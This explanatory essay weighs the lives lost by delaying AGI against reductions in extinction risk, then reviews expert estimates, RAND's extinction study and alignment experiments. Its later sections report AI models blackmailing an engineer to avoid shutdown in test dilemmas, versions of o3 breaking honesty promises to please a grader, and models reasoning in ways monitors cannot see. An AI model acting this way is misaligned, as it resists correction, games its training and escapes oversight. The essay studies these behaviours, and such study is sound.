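Max More made this argument in 2000, in the Extropy Institute's reply to Bill Joy. He wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings, and saw it happening every day, "one by one". He called ageing and death a "serial extinction", and complained that crowds protested against genetically modified crops but never demanded faster research on ageing. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might be saved from hell. More thought Joy had made relinquishment look safe by ignoring the billions of people who would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies could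 cure.

"Serial extinction" is a metaphor. Everyone who was alive in 1850 has died, but humanity isn't extinct, because many of them had children. Even so, anyone who thinks extinction is bad only because people die has to weigh those deaths against the ones that delay would cause.

Bostrom wrote in the *Transhumanist FAQ* that about 150,000 people died every day, so delaying life-extension technologies by a week would lead to about a million more deaths. He was writing about life extension and the technologies that make it possible, not about AGI in particular. In the same document he advised people to minimise existential risk, but he didn't work out how large a reduction in that risk would justify a week's delay.

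### How much safer would a year's delay have to make us?

At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 55 million deaths, or about 0.67% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay therefore saves more of them than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.67 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%. That is a cut of about 1 in 55,000 for each day of delay.

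More generally, let $D$ be the number of deaths a day, $T$ the length of the delay in days, $N$ the number of people alive, and $q$ the chance that AGI would deliver the cures. Delay pays if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{q\,D\,T}{N}.$$

The figure of 0.67 points assumes that $q$ is 1 and that AGI would end all these deaths at once, including those from murders and car crashes. If AGI has only a one-in-five chance of delivering the cures, a year's delay leads to 11 million more deaths on average, and the threshold falls to about 0.13 points.

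Even if the cures took ten years to reach everyone after AGI arrived, rather than reaching them at once, a year's delay would still postpone the cures by a year and lead to about a year's worth of deaths that they would have prevented. The delay would lead to fewer deaths if people used the extra year to build the laboratories and drug factories that the cures required, or if ordinary medicine found some of the cures first.

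The threshold also depends on how many years of life each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. If AGI made the old young again, an 85-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as many centuries as a child would. But if it gave the old only ten more years, and the average person lost 40 years to extinction, the threshold would be about 0.17 points.

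The threshold is lower if AGI is very dangerous. If AGI would still have a 50% chance of killing everyone after the delay, anyone who died waiting would have had about a 50% chance of being killed by it anyway. The delay would then need to cut the risk by only about 0.33 percentage points.

But delay helps only if it makes AGI safer. If nobody learns anything about safety during a year's delay, 55 million lives are lost without reducing the danger, and if less careful companies catch up in that time, the danger could increase. Delay also can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who counts only people now alive, is sure that AGI would end all deaths, and puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% should oppose a year's delay even if it would make AGI perfectly safe.

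### Ten million years or eighteen months

The calculation changes enormously if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

Despite this apparent case for hurrying, Bostrom gave priority to reducing existential risk. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts a few decades late loses very little of its future, while one that goes extinct loses all of it. For a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, he concluded, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. If only people now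 alive count, the same cut is worth a delay of about 18 months.

Bostrom noticed this difference in 2003, writing that people who hold a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway, must balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. Few people would let cancer go uncured for ten million years to gain one percentage point of safety. But it is hard to believe that future generations don't matter at all, and there could be so many future people that giving them even a little weight would justify waiting much longer than 18 months.

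### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, who wants to accelerate AI, thinks we should mostly ignore what might happen in a billion years because nobody can predict it. People don't accept a devastating war on the grounds that it will do good in the very distant future, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He thinks advocates of delay would have to show that it would permanently change where civilisation ends up, not just that it would keep people in charge for longer. Barnett also doubts that human extinction would leave the future empty, since AIs might build a civilisation of their own.

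Barnett is right that most effects of a policy fade or become impossible to trace, but extinction is an exception. If everyone dies next year, we can be confident that there will be no people in a million years, even though we can't predict what they would otherwise have been doing. It is much harder to know whether a particular delay would prevent extinction, and Barnett's argument is stronger on that question.

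He also points out that in stories about AI killing everyone, the AI usually has extraordinary powers. An AI that could quickly invent molecular machines to destroy humanity could presumably use similar machines to cure ageing, so people who fear such an AI have good reason not to set $q$ very low. But as Sotala observed, being able to do something doesn't imply having a motive to do it.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one. Both judgments fit the break-even calculation, in which the cut must be at least about 0.67 points to justify a one-year delay and 6.7 points to justify ten years. Most of the disagreement is about cases in between, and about whether delay reduces the risk at all.

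Barnett argues that people made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia safer mainly by using them and fixing what went wrong, rather than by stopping to think. This is true, and it counts against a long pause in which nobody uses new AI systems. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one killed only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. The comparison supports using AIs whose worst failures people could survive, but offers little support for using one that could kill everyone.

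A reader suggested speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general ones. Barnett replied that this wouldn't save nearly as many lives, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, which needed an industry able to produce liquid helium on a large scale. He is probably right that medical AI can't replace AGI, but it could still save some of the people who would otherwise die during a delay.

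### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compared building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette as critics had, because everyone alive is going to die anyway and about 170,000 people die every day.

He assumed that the average person has 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and the average person would live another 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives people more years on average than never launching when

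$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true whenever $x$ is below about 97%.

This doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, because a total of years doesn't reflect who gets them. If launching killed 97 people out of 100 and gave the other three 1,400 years each, the total would be 4,200 years, more than the 4,000 the 100 would otherwise have had. Bostrom recognised that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and in later versions of the model he gave extra years less and less value. The 97% also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it is an argument against a permanent ban and not against a delay.

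The surgery comparison also fails because a heart patient can refuse an operation that risks only her own life, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that killed everyone. Humanity might also survive without the "operation", even though each of us will die.

To find the best delay, Bostrom supposed that the chance of disaster starts at $p_0$ and that safety work reduces it at a steady rate $s$. With $m_0$ as the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and $m_1$ as the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), the number of years to wait is

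$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It gives these delays:

| Safety work cuts the risk each year by | If the risk starts at 20% | If the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest waits are for progress in between.

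These delays are probably too short. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times as many as really occur. With the actual death rate, the wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom argued that the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems. Once they have a machine capable of AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expected very fast progress for weeks or months, then slower progress once the easy problems ran out. His advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that companies should move quickly to the point where they could launch AGI, then perhaps pause for months or a few years. This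 makes sense if the machine is safe to study, but if it could escape or deceive its testers, that would be the most dangerous point to pause.

He also listed ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could leap forward when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

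How much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old who cared only about her own survival would gain from a year's delay if it cut the risk by about 0.07 percentage points, whereas her great-grandmother, with perhaps a 10% chance of dying that year, might want a cut of nearly ten points. Bostrom thought the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay. But he acknowledged that a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake.

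In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent". That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who wrote that his models did not by themselves support any particular policy. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he added that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but might never write it. Judging by his 2003 paper, he would have recommended much more patience in that analysis.

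### Waiting 60 to 90 days

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026) recognizes that delaying AI could mean more deaths from disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he had become worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and thought that an extra year or two before it reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in calls for a pause in 2023, because he thought that using the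 models available then to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Like Bostrom, he thinks extra time is more useful when researchers have something powerful to study.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

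If this postponed AGI by 90 days, about 13.5 million lives would be lost, and the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.16 percentage points to make up for them. But the total delay could differ from 90 days, because companies would have to wait again after each new model and could keep working with their older models during each wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

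The break-even calculation gives these thresholds, all at 150,000 deaths a day:

| Delay to AGI | Lives it would cost | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days (repeated 14-day waits) | 5.6 million | 0.07 points |
| 90 days (a single wait) | 13.5 million | 0.16 points |
| 126 days (repeated 60-day waits) | 19 million | 0.23 points |
| 2 years | 110 million | 1.3 points |
| 10 years | 550 million | 6.7 points |

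If Amodei is right that delaying AGI by a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, the delay is probably worth the lives lost. Cutting the risk from 5% to 3%, for example, would justify a two-year delay. But Gould and Bostock don't think his proposals would delay AGI that long. Even a small reduction in risk would justify a short delay, though such a delay may achieve very little.

Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the longer wait Amodei recommended, and mentions investors' pressure to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use a delay well, though nobody knows how much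 the repairs reduced the chance of extinction. If a rival launches AGI when it would have anyway, Anthropic's wait causes no extra deaths but may not prevent any.

Some people oppose even a modest slowdown. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of "doomerism" and of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that suit the company. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported Amodei's September essay but policymakers had mixed reactions.

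Others think Amodei is offering far too little. Häggström, who wants the AI race to stop, had compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first essay to slowing down to 50. After seeing the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

The non-profit AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes the American and Chinese governments postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and recommends that real governments do the same. More than half a billion people could die because of the delay. Somebody who counts only living people and expects AGI to deliver the cures should reject the plan if they put the risk of extinction in 2030 at 5%, but support it if they put the risk at 30% and think ten years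 of work would halve it.

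## What do experts, scenario studies and tests of present AI show?

Well-informed people disagree widely about the chance that AGI would cause human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" ranging from less than 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). There are no past cases of AGI to check these estimates against, but researchers have surveyed experts, studied how an AI might kill everyone, and tested existing systems.

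### What AI researchers said in 2023

One of the largest surveys dates from 2023, when a project called AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it had invited. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

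The mean is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. If nine researchers say 5% and the tenth says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. Neither figure describes a consensus. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Because the question uses "or", the survey doesn't show how many researchers expect extinction and how many expect something like gradual disempowerment. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that everyone dies should answer 10%, and so should one who sees no chance of that but a 10% chance that people live on for ever under the control of machines. If the researchers answered consistently, the median for extinction alone is at most 5% and could be far lower.

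They may not have answered consistently. AI Impacts asked another group how likely the same outcomes were to result from people being unable to control advanced AI. The median should have been lower, since this question left out every other way AI could cause those outcomes, but it was 10%, twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a particular danger to mind. The answers are therefore not precise measurements.

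Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a similar survey of people who came to a discussion at Harvard. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The question was slightly different and AI had improved since 2023, but people who choose to attend a discussion of existential risk are probably more worried than most. The 15% who answered the AI Impacts survey may also have differed from those who did not, though it is hard to say in which direction.

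### Do the experts know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

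This makes the average researcher's lack of worry weaker evidence against the danger, because people can't have found a flaw in an argument they've never heard. But it doesn't show that the worried experts are right, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. To learn whether the arguments themselves change minds, researchers would have to show them to randomly chosen experts and check whether their views changed.

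In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on short-term questions gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Specialists in AI risk and related fields gave 3%. These figures are clearer than those from AI Impacts because the tournament asked about extinction separately, defining it as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. But the forecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in 2025. They had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to give their low extinction figure less weight but not to ignore it, because they could be wrong about the speed of AI progress and still right that people would survive it.

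More recent forecasts are higher than theirs but still fairly low. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The same paper presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as a probability of extinction, but Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes disasters that people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns about this sort of confusion, but its own list has the same problem. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, which was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future soon after building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die at 20%.

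Some researchers have recently talked explicitly about extinction. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He meant within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets that beside two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. These estimates can't be averaged, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about what governments will do.

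Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the joined question about extinction and disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are not equivalent to 241 independent expert opinions. They probably repeat what people have already said, including in the famous surveys.

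People who understand AI take the danger seriously, so nobody can dismiss it as a mistake only outsiders make. But people can know how to build a language model without knowing how a superintelligence would treat humans, or whether a few islanders would survive it.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, assumed that an AI might try to cause human extinction and examined whether it could. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

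The team found that people would be hard to wipe out because they are numerous, widespread and adaptable. It thought that even a war using all the world's nuclear weapons, more than 12,000, would most likely leave survivors, despite the fallout and the cold, dark years that might follow. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000. An AI would then have to find the survivors, many of them in isolated places, or stop them from rebuilding.

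Geoengineering differs in that it could make the whole planet uninhabitable, leaving people no refuge. But an AI would have to produce heat-trapping gases on an enormous industrial scale, and keep doing so without people stopping it.

The team could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction by any of these means. It could not rule out pathogens or geoengineering either. It concluded that an AI would need four things:

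- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the RAND study found AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could cause great devastation if people gave it the aim, the access and the power to make decisions. This is reassuring about accidents, because extinction would take a long series of actions and people would have time to respond to the early ones. One bad decision by an AI in charge of a power grid could still be a catastrophe.

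RAND's requirement that the AI aim at extinction can still be compatible with the indifference argument, because an AI that wanted only paperclips might decide to kill everyone as a step towards making more of them. People might also die without any such plan. Machines that covered the Earth's farmland with factories and solar panels could starve the last survivors without knowing where they were. RAND was studying attacks, so its results have little bearing on a world that machines have already taken over.

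If clever people look for a way to do something and fail, that is some evidence that it is difficult, but weaker evidence about what a much cleverer mind could find. A medieval general asked to list the ways of destroying a city would not have mentioned nuclear weapons. Still, being unable to rule something out doesn't make it likely. The study is a reason to lower the estimated chance of extinction from AIs of roughly human ability, which would struggle with several of the four requirements, but it is much less informative about superintelligence.

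### Safe because it is weak

RAND asked what an AI could do. Tests of present systems can also show how AIs behave and whether people can influence that behavior. These tests are relevant to two premises of the indifference argument: that people won't manage to give a powerful AI values that protect them, and that any good values it has may not last as it becomes more capable.

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, it argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations. "Misalignment" means that an AI's goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. Anthropic based this argument partly on its experience with earlier models. It listed as one limitation of the report that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly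 with scale".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

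Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A longer investigation might have found more reasons for concern or reassurance.

The reviewers judged that current models pose a low risk, but this is compatible with the models having either good values or terrible ones. Similarly, a lion cub is safe to hold because it is small, so holding one teaches a person little about how it will behave at three years old.

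This weakness may not last. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models, as they stood on 15 July, was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning about AI speeding up AI research.

### Can training give an AI good values?

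In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some behaved very badly. In one dilemma, a model working for a company discovered that an engineer named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. They often reasoned, much as Omohundro had predicted, that they couldn't achieve their goal if they no longer existed.

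Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

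The team got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, using conversations in which the AI itself faced no dilemma. In these, a person asked for advice about a situation in which they could get something they wanted by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The model then behaved better when it was tempted itself. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution" (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate rose to 19%.

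They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments, similar improvements persisted through later training by reward.

These results are evidence against the idea that training can teach an AI only to imitate particular examples. They support Goertzel's view that people can influence what an AI values, and that its goals won't be random. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values. This also supports Goertzel's view, but it is a warning that the same good examples can teach different lessons, depending on what the AI has learned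 about the reasons for them.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score but not its behavior in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this. The researchers don't know whether their better methods will keep working on more capable models, and they write that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

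Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which some training carried over and some did not. But if the failures are common, the successes are a weak basis for trusting an AI in a situation where nobody has tested it.

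### An AI that wants to please its grader

A model can also learn to behave well for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores what the model does, and training strengthens whatever earns high scores. Developers hope the model will learn to do good work, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

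Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

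This is how often they broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning first. A model that prioritized what OpenAI's leaders wanted would have done the opposite. In another example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one because it had seen that the grader would reward even numbers.

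The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also found that training a different model to cheat on tests made it much more responsive to graders, and the average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

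The experiment used versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI sold, and tested them mainly on programming. Safety training might have removed some of the tendency. But more training in useful skills had made the model pursue a high score more and its developers' intentions less. If AIs are to keep good values as they improve, one would hope for the opposite effect. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores on almost any task.

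This behavior does not mean that o3 would kill people. A model that pursues high scores will treat people well as long as they control the scores and reward it for doing so. The danger is that a model powerful enough to take control of the scoring would no longer depend on people for high scores, and would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to stop them from interfering.

### Why good behaviour now doesn't settle the matter

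Hubinger thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human being. He has also put the chance of extinction above 10%. These opinions are consistent because we should expect a weak AI to behave well whether or not a stronger one would be dangerous.

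Tests of an AI's values are informative only to the extent that an AI with bad values would fail them. Suppose that before testing an AI, we think there is an 80% chance that it cares about people and a 20% chance that it cares only about approval. If both kinds of AI would pass every test, the chance that it cares about people is still 80% after a pass. If the kind that cares only about approval would fail half the time, a pass raises that chance to about 89%.

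Many present models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal that they are thinking about how they will be graded. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 mentioned its grader in 30% to 32% of the transcripts from tests designed to bring this out. But they also cite a study of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a tool for inspecting the model's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when it had written nothing about one. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The progress that makes AIs more useful may therefore also be making it easier for a bad one to pass tests. This is partly why Lindsey's team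 now concentrates on looking inside the models instead of relying on what they write.

More testing would help with ordinary failures. If an AI passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations of the same kind. We can't infer from this how it would act in a different kind of situation, such as one where it had a real chance to take over the world. Researchers can't safely give it that chance. They can invent a story in which it has one, but a capable AI may notice that it is a story.
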